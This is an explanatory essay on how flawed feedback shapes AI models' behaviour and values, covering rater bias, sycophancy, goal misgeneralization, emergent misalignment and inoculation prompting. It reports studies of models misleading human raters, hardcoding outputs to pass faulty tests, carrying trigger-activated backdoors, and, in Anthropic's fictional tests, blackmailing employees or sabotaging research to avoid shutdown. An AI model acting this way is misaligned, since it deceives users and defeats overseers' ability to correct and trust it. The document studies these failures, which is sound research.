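Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how often raters agree, but high agreement can come from shared mistakes as well as from accuracy. On a question with two options, two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases. If they were just as accurate but always made the same mistakes, they would agree in every case.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, and all three agreed on 57.8%. If every pair had a right answer and the experts erred independently, each expert must have been right about 83% of the time. If they were all wrong together on a tenth of the pairs and erred independently on the rest, the same 71.4% agreement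 would mean that each was right only about 72% of the time.

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That limit is too low if the errors are independent, because a model that always chose the better report would match an individual expert 83% of the time.

AI judges agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, while AI annotators agreed on more than 90%. In *M-GATE* (2026), correlations between raters' scores on a multilingual benchmark were 0.69 to 0.72 between people and 0.79 to 0.86 between AI judges. If both groups had measured the same thing with independent errors, the correlation between a person and an AI judge should have been about √(0.70 × 0.83) ≈ 0.76. One human rater's correlations with the AI judges were only 0.59 to 0.70. The AI judges therefore seem to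 have shared a bias or a skill that this person did not have.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges carried about two effective votes. A standard formula for averaging correlated measurements shows how this can happen. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation a hundred judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. *JABER* (2026) lists several likely causes of correlated errors, including judges that come from the same model family or had the same training data, prompts or criteria.

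Comparing an AI judge with people doesn't solve the problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that an AI judge that repeats people's mistakes will agree with them, so any test that uses human labels as its reference has the same limitation.

### Random noise in preferences

Training on comparisons can tolerate a lot of random error, as the arithmetic of label noise would suggest. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with errors added to preference data. When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the preferences were wrong, but did harm at 50%, when the preferences carried no information.

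Three types of noise did about equal harm in those experiments, but all three were artificial, so the result may not extend to biases that people share. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also reports that win rates fell as noise increased, even though one of its models became slightly better at predicting preferences.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. Such estimates are uncertain because there is no answer key for which reply is better. If the errors were random, the Youden index would be 1 − 2 × 0.39 = 0.22. That is low but positive, so a reward model with enough data could still learn the right preferences.

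But according to the same paper, disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the average can be misleading. Suppose 35% of the labels are wrong on four fifths of the prompts and 55% are wrong on the rest. The overall rate is still 39%, but the wrong reply wins most comparisons on a fifth of the prompts, and more labels would not help there, as with the crossed 7s.

### Biases that raters share

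People tend to prefer longer answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an AI annotator that followed a rule favoring length reproduced 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models, and 57.7% in another dataset. Guessing would reproduce 50%, so the tendency is weak. Some of it may be justified, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated style from quality by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon, vagueness or flattery. They compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. They also examined the human choices used to train the reward models. In that training data, people chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when the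 other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

The reward models had much stronger preferences. They favored the more structured version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and on jargon they differed from the human majority in more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, reward models and AI judges differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. So a harmful bias in a reward model may begin as a slight preference in the ratings, and asking the raters directly may not reveal it.

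The evidence on flattery is mixed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who received sycophantic replies rated them higher in quality, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to return. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right and were less inclined to repair interpersonal conflict. Flattery may work better on its target than on a third party rating it, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

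People also miss errors when finding them creates work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels an AI system had suggested. When they had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, they missed more errors, and paying the best performers extra made no meaningful difference. These mistakes all go in the same direction, toward accepting what the AI produced.

Agreement rates are weak evidence for the intuitive idea that people find plausible errors hardest to catch. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) uses them to argue this about Persian idioms, because two native speakers agreed on 94.0% of verdicts about a weaker model's answers and 86.5% of verdicts about answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model. After correction for chance, however, agreement was lower for the weaker model (0.58 versus 0.82).

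### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can have a large effect on a model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons. A standard reward model turns this preference into a difference in reward equal to its log-odds:

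ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Under the penalty formula from earlier, training can then multiply the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With β at 0.1, that is a factor of about 58. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training would agree about 94% of the time afterward. The raters preferred the agreeing reply only 60 to 40, but training rewards the model every time it gives that reply, so it learns to give it almost always.

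Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

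They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement and more truthful on the others. Optimization therefore amplifies whatever the reward favors, which in this test was correction more often than not. The test used reward models rather than people, so some of the bias may have come from the models' own errors.

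Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may prefer answers that match their own mistaken beliefs. They have not tested this. If they are right, independent raters would help, but only on questions where those raters do not share the prompt writer's mistaken beliefs.

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

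Replacing people with AI raters doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model stated preferences while following a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to those preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Forcing that weight to be zero or negative made the reward less sensitive to users' opinions. This fix works only for biases someone has already identified. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting for length alone can redirect training toward related features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

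### When raters could not check the answer

The best-known experiment on misleading human raters is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The reward for answers came from models trained on human judgments, while the reward for programs came from passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

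They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
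| Stories, ratings for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so training had mainly made their answers more convincing. On the stories, the models learned to invent better evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. When the reward for this task was based on ratings, people's verdicts ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing between the two possible answers. The programs became harder to read, and even broken ones often passed every test the raters wrote.

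Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report in their full account for ICLR Blogposts that the training software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see any of the stories. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model had a way to find the right answer, so training could reward little besides persuasiveness.

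Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they have not ruled out that the improved model also misleads people.

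Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that many developers cut long inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates people who don't have time to read it. This fairly represents an overseer who can't check the work, but the model being trained couldn't see the evidence either. A highly capable model, by contrast, might know the right answer and have to choose between that and an answer people will like. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead.

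### The GPT-4o update

A clearer case of shared human bias comes from ChatGPT, a product with hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

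The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not publish a test of each change on its own, so its account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

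OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied on the same kind of approval used in training. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will score well in both the trial and training. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

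### Two ways to fit human judgments

A model trained on human judgments might learn to report either what is true or what people would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains why training may not distinguish between the two.

They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, and the problem is getting it to report the tampering to people.

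An obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which can use the system's internal predictions to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases they can label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the system's internal predictions about the diamond into words. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer.

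| Case | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it on camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief fakes the video | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give identical answers on easy cases, so even a million accurate labels on those cases would favor neither one. Adding cases with a faked video would make things worse, because people would label them incorrectly and training would reward the human simulator for matching the mistake. More cameras or more careful raters would let people label more cases correctly, but the two reporters would still differ on the cases people couldn't judge.

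The distinction between random and shared errors also matters most here. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random slips, neither reporter can predict them, so both match 980 labels. If all 20 come from a camera angle that fools everyone, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels while the direct translator still matches 980, so training favors the human simulator.

When more than one reporter fits the labels, the result depends on which is easier for training to find. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one that is. A direct translator has to connect human concepts to the system's own way of representing the world, which may be very different and far more detailed, so simulating a person could be simpler in some cases.

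Several proposals try to favor the direct translator without better labels. One rewards reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore most of it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with that state without becoming more honest.

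These arguments show that accurate labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't show how likely a dishonest one is. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible case where a method would fail. They also say it is plausible at first glance that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, since translating what the system already knows may be the most natural way to answer.

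### Can a rough pointer be enough?

Optimists build on that last point to reply that a capable model has probably learned from its pretraining data to distinguish true statements from false ones, or helpful replies from unhelpful ones. Human labels then only need to show which distinction people mean. A few wrong labels would not matter much as long as the intended concept fits the labels better than any other concept the model finds as easily.

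Some models can do well on a task without any human labels for it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces a method called internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that fit together well according to the model and then trains the model on them. The researchers tested it on checking mathematical answers, judging whether statements were true, and predicting which replies people would prefer. It matched training on the correct labels in all three tasks and did better than training on crowdworkers' labels.

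They also used the method to train a chat assistant without human preference labels. On average, it matched one trained on the high-quality human labels used for a commercial product. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming.

The labels in this method still depend indirectly on people. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that the missing supervision comes from the pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of human text. Coherence measures how probable a whole set of answers is under the model, so it can help only if the model's prior favors the right ones. A set of popular misconceptions can also be coherent. The method's success on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is encouraging because a model that answered as most people do should have done badly. But the correct answers to such questions are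 widely available in writing, which may not be true of questions that no person can answer.

Training on easy cases sometimes carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues found that strong models could solve some hard problems that their weak supervisors got wrong, but training on easy chess puzzles did not help with the hardest puzzles. The puzzles also don't test the concern about human simulators, because the training labels were correct moves, so little in the training pushed the model to learn how a fallible person would answer.

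Their test with the supervisor's verdict written into each question comes closer, and in it the students barely improved on their supervisors. A more capable model may have a clearer concept of the truth for a rough label to point to, but it will also have a clearer idea of what the labeler believes.

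## Can feedback that produces good behavior leave a model's values unshaped?

Feedback can leave part of a model's values unshaped. Values that lead to the same behavior in every training case earn the same rewards, so the signal doesn't favor any of them. The same is true of the direct translator and the human simulator.

Suppose raters reward an assistant for refusing to help users forge signatures. The assistant might refuse because it aims to protect the person whose signature would be forged, because it aims to please raters, or because it has learned to turn down such requests in a chat. The raters see the same refusals in every case. The difference appears only later, for example when the assistant is working alone with a company's signing software and a forged approval would finish the job.

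The penalty formula from earlier, applied to values, helps show how much depends on the cases where they differ. In the formula, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(d/β). As a simplification, we can apply it to two dispositions instead. If both earn the same rewards, d is 0 and the multiplier is 1, so the odds between them stay where earlier training left them, however long the feedback continues.

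Suppose that pleasing raters starts out three times as likely as protecting people, and that the two lead to different behavior in 2% of training cases. If the raters judge all of those cases correctly, d averages 0.02. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), the odds shift by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, which makes protecting people about 2.5 times as likely as pleasing raters. With β at 0.1, the factor is only 1.2, and pleasing raters remains more likely. If the raters misjudged those 2% of cases, they would shift the odds further toward pleasing raters, even if they judged the other 98% correctly.

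### Correct rewards, wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of ambiguity in simple video games. In one of them, CoinRun, a small neural network controls a character that starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character generally ran past it to the end. The network could still get through the level but was heading for the wrong place, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization.

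The rewards were correct, but they never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the network went for the coin much more often, and more randomization helped further.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewards hadn't favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up whichever goal is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the network achieves it more often. In a third game, the network earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce. When the researchers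 made keys plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to averaging. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels. A character that always runs to the end collects 99% of the possible reward, so fixing its behavior on the hundredth level barely raises the average. Training can instead minimize the largest regret on any level, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. The hundredth level then matters most. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximately successful training to maximize average reward, but not approximately successful training to minimize the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods resisted the problem better, though they didn't always find the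 solution the theory describes.

A developer who uses this approach still needs training cases in which the two goals lead to different behavior, and correct rewards in those cases. Both are easy to arrange when the goal involves a coin, but with values, someone first has to think of the situations in which the behavior would differ.

### Do models come to value reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that a model trained on rewards does not, by default, end up valuing the rewards themselves. A reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. The computations active at that moment concern trash and cans, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. If the robot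 pressed the button, it would also come to care less about trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner argues that training for high reward selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies the reward, so it doesn't specifically favor models that seek reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner and Langosco et al. both compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

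Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select the first approach. Both approaches would score the same if the reward matched the task perfectly, and the discussion that followed focused on how often the reward and the task differ. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that if the reward always deviates a little from any other goal, a model that reasons about reward can always score slightly higher. Steve Byrnes replied that a small advantage doesn't always determine which policy training selects, since other features of the training may favor a different one. He also argued that a model might come to care about the task early on, before it has explored the cases where cheating earns more reward.

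Systematic errors by overseers create the cases in which seeking reward scores higher than doing the task. But a model that exploits an error need not value reward. The models that learned to write "python" for a faulty verifier needed only a habit of writing the word. Turner's argument is also weaker for language models than for robots that learn from scratch. A language model has read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have some reasoning about reward that training can strengthen. The essay acknowledges that pretraining changes the starting point in a way Turner had not analyzed.

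### Insecure code and anti-human views

A training signal can also change values that it never addressed. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code, meaning code with flaws an attacker could use, began to misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, they became more inclined to promote anti-human views. This is called emergent misalignment.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three narrow datasets. One contained insecure code, and another contained examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The third, which they created, contained nothing harmful, only questions about art, music and literature with answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the model misbehave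 more broadly, but closely matched control datasets, such as one with popular tastes, did not.

These labels directly taught the model to write bad programs or to like odd music. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model also treated the examples as evidence about the kind of assistant that would produce them. An assistant that slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways, so training the model to write such programs also makes the rest of that character more likely. This explanation is convincing for insecure code but less convincing for recorder solos, where the model would have to associate unpopular taste with ill will.

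A model with emergent misalignment answers some questions badly and others well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the pattern depends partly on the model's prior. They recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning them on the narrow examples. They could predict from that activity alone how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule for one dataset to look for a run that learned the narrow examples equally well with less misalignment on other questions, but found no strong example.

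### The same examples under a different prompt

Changing the prompt worked much better. Tan and colleagues left every question and answer in the three datasets unchanged, but put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. They trained the model on these examples and then tested it without the sentence. The broad misbehavior almost disappeared with all three datasets, but the model still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. They call the technique inoculation prompting.

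Tan and colleagues showed the effect more clearly with harmless habits. They trained a model on simple mathematics questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model carried both habits over to ordinary conversation. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but often still used capitals. In another version, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish examples only, the model reliably replied in French.

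The arithmetic of fine-tuning suggests why this works. The push that a label gives to a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model would normally begin its answer with a Spanish word 1% of the time, and the prompt raises that to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, or to about a twentieth of its size. Training then changes little because the prompt has already made the Spanish word likely.

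A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes this with a simple model. Training moves a trait toward the level the feedback favors, and a share k of the movement carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the feedback favors replies that score 8 out of 10 for brevity, and a language model normally scores 2. Training without a special prompt raises the score by 6 points. If a prompt has raised the score to 7, training adds only 1 point, and only a share of that carries over. If the prompt raises it to 9, training makes the language model less brief. The paper's strongest assumption is that k stays roughly constant. In a test with about 1,700 training instructions, the feedback favored replies that were both playful and brief. With a suitable prompt during training, the language model became almost as playful as it would have without one, and hardly any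 briefer.

The meaning of the prompt matters, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that any added sentence would work. When Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code with a prompt about a coding assistant whose programs often contain a subtle error, emergent misalignment fell. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. They also taught a small Qwen model that an assistant named Alice always writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on this association could then keep the model from picking up capitals in later training, though the same prompt had not worked before the model learned the association.

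Inoculation may change when a model misbehaves more than whether it can. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts still brought out broad misbehavior in an inoculated model. One was "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for broad misbehavior and had not appeared in training. If values are dispositions that hold across situations, this model's values have improved in most situations and stayed bad in a few.

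Another of their experiments shows how ordinary testing can miss misaligned behavior. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with an unusual marker in the user's message, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the marker. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned ones otherwise, so an overseer who never typed the marker would have seen only aligned answers. A training prompt that described an evil assistant triggered by "an unusual token" largely prevented the misaligned answers, even though it never identified the token. A prompt that described an evil assistant without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

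In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar pattern in training that resembled its production runs. Models that learned to hack rewards began to misbehave in other ways, and reframing the hacking during training reduced this other misbehavior. The reframing doesn't change what earns a reward, so a developer who examined only the rewards could not have predicted which model would misbehave more.

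### Correct answers that increase cheating

The right prompt can limit the damage from bad examples, and *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed that good examples can do harm under the wrong prompt. The model had to write programs, and the tests for each problem included one that was wrong. An honest program would fail that test, but a model could pass it by cheating, for example by adding a special case that returned the expected output.

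The researchers had a model solve the problems under a prompt that encouraged this kind of hacking. They threw out every solution in which the model cheated, then trained the model on the rest without the prompt. Every final answer in the training data was correct, yet the model became more likely to cheat, even on test problems from the same source as the training problems.

Each solution in the training data came with the model's written reasoning, and training makes that reasoning more likely as well as the solution. Azarbal and colleagues found that 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noticed that one was wrong. A model trained on reasoning about how to pass tests could later reason the same way and reach a dishonest answer. This explanation is incomplete, though, because half of the traces never mentioned tests, and when the researchers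 looked at ten at random, seven seemed innocent.

The traits and gaps account fits this result too. Even honest solutions are probably a little more focused on tests than the model's usual work when the prompt encourages hacking. Training on them without that prompt pushes the model's usual work in that direction.

The dataset had only 146 examples, and a few disguised hacks might have slipped through. The researchers checked many of the examples by hand and removed the two or three that an automated judge had missed. The result therefore shows that an accurate verifier is not enough. This one had a Youden index of essentially 1 for the final answers, but it did not assess the reasoning behind them.

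The same mechanism can also help the developer. In later work, Azarbal and other researchers generated answers using prompts that discourage misbehavior, paired those answers with more permissive prompts, and trained the model on the pairs. The model then practices behaving well under prompts that leave room for misbehavior.

### Training aimed at values

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, is the most detailed public account of an attempt to train a production model's values. It examines a failure that had appeared in the company's Claude 4 models, among others. In fictional tests, a model pursuing some goal worked through a company's email and learned that the company was about to shut it down. Claude sometimes tried to prevent this by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an employee over an affair.

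The researchers concluded that a gap in the company's training was largely responsible for such behavior. They had also considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded it, or whether some unrelated part of the training had generalized badly. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats with a user. This had worked well for models used mainly for chat, but it included no cases in which the model acted on its own with tools. In those cases, the model behaved according to its pretraining, which includes plenty of science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.

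One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Training had tied good conduct to the Claude character. The feedback had produced good behavior in chat but left the model's conduct elsewhere largely unshaped.

In a first attempt to reduce misbehavior, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on those. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

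| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of exactly the right behavior, in nearly the same situations, removed only a third of the misbehavior. For the much better result in the next row, the researchers generated the responses under a prompt that encouraged the model to think about ethics and openness, then deleted the prompt before training. Azarbal and colleagues followed the same procedure with a bad prompt, which made their model cheat. In both experiments, the outcome depended heavily on something in the responses that grading them only as right or wrong would have missed.

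They also tried selecting responses with the reward model that Anthropic was using for ordinary feedback, and the results were worse than with the simple filter. They believe that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at identifying appropriate behavior in these situations. It made errors in the same area as Claude, so its feedback could not have corrected Claude's.

The advice data was quite unlike the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical problem and the model advises them, without tools and without any threat to the model itself. It matched the best result from similar dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the data. On a separate, broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, whereas training on dilemmas like the tests had brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model trained on such dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the tests. Yet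 it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models that did not train on them. (Those models differ in many other ways, so that comparison alone would prove little.)

The advice data worked because Claude had rewritten each response before training to follow Anthropic's constitution for the model, a statement of how it should act and why. When the model was trained on advice on the same subject without that rewriting, it misbehaved in 19% of cases, barely less than with no additional training.

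Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that misbehaved in 22% of the tests, rewrote the responses. It could already explain good conduct when given the relevant part of the constitution. So even this success looks partly like elicitation, in which training led the model to act on its existing understanding in more situations. That is encouraging if the model has the understanding, but it offers less hope for cases where neither the model nor the constitution has a good answer.

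Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's starting point before any feedback. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AI systems behave well, followed by a standard set of chats. The best mixture reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and some described only difficult conversations with users. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. The documents changed how the model behaved under temptation, even though no rater or verifier had scored its behavior in them.

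More varied training also helped. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats, behavior in the tests improved slightly faster, even though the tools were no use for the requests. With the descriptions added, the model was at least being trained to behave well in a setting that looked more like the ones where it had failed.

The researchers point out limits to this improvement. After the training on documents, the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", which suggests that they had learned about the character without fully adopting it. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its other training encouraged hacking. A score of zero in three kinds of fictional scenario is also little evidence of how a model would behave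 in untested ones.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who studies Claude's internal workings at the same company, gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post also mentions that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions and have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems. Because the post sets out a research plan rather than reporting an experiment, it can't show how often such training fails. Still, its assessment is consistent with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training barely carried over to new situations and had to search for kinds that did.

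### Why values are harder to test than mathematics

Feedback does change a model's values. If it didn't, training on insecure code would have affected only the code models write, and training on stories about well-behaved machines would not have reduced blackmail. But the change doesn't always match what the signal appears to teach. The same labels led to different values under different prompts, and training on correct labels increased cheating.

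It is risky to draw conclusions about values from the experiments on mathematics. A correct solution is correct whatever produced it, so when random rewards bring out a good method that a model already had, the developer loses little by misunderstanding why the model now solves more problems. But a model's reasons for behaving well determine what it does in situations that the tests left out. A model that can tell when it is in training might even comply strategically and behave differently afterward.

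The prior is also less dependable for good conduct than for arithmetic. Most writing about arithmetic agrees on the answers, so strengthening a model's usual approach will often help. Writing about AI systems includes both loyal assistants and murderous computers, and a model has learned to continue both kinds of story. Training that only strengthens existing tendencies could therefore bring out either kind of behavior.

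Averages are also less informative about values than about skills. A model that gets 97% of mathematics problems right is a good mathematician. But if an AI system with access to company email took the unethical option in 3% of tempting situations, and thousands of companies used it, it would regularly act unethically. Random errors in the ratings might be harmless on average but still leave the model's behavior in rare cases undecided, because there are too few such cases for the errors to cancel out.

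Training on problems that resemble the test is a normal way to improve at mathematics. When the test measures a model's values, however, Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can stop misbehavior on the test while it continues elsewhere, undetected by the test. They therefore prefer to judge a method on tests that don't resemble its training data.

Even a broad test is useful only if someone thinks to run it. If a developer had trained a model to enjoy out-of-tune recorder solos, they would naturally check its taste in music, and the model would pass, but few people would think to ask it about the future of humanity.

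## How can an overseer tell whether the training signal did the work?

To find out whether a training signal mattered, an overseer can change the signal, train again and see whether the behavior changes. This takes at least one more training run, because the overseer can't tell from a single model's score what a different signal would have produced.

The second copy should differ from the first only in its training signal. Each version needs several runs, because two runs with the same signal can produce very different results by chance.

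### Random rewards as a control

The simplest alternative signal is a coin flip, which carries no information about which answers are right. The overseer trains a second copy of the model on coin flips and compares its score with the original's. Any gain in the second copy must come from something other than information about the right answers, provided nobody uses the answer key to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

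The MATH-500 results from Shao and colleagues allow a quick calculation. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 29.1 points and coin flips raised it by 21.4, which leaves

29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points

By this reckoning, about a quarter of the gain needed correct rewards.

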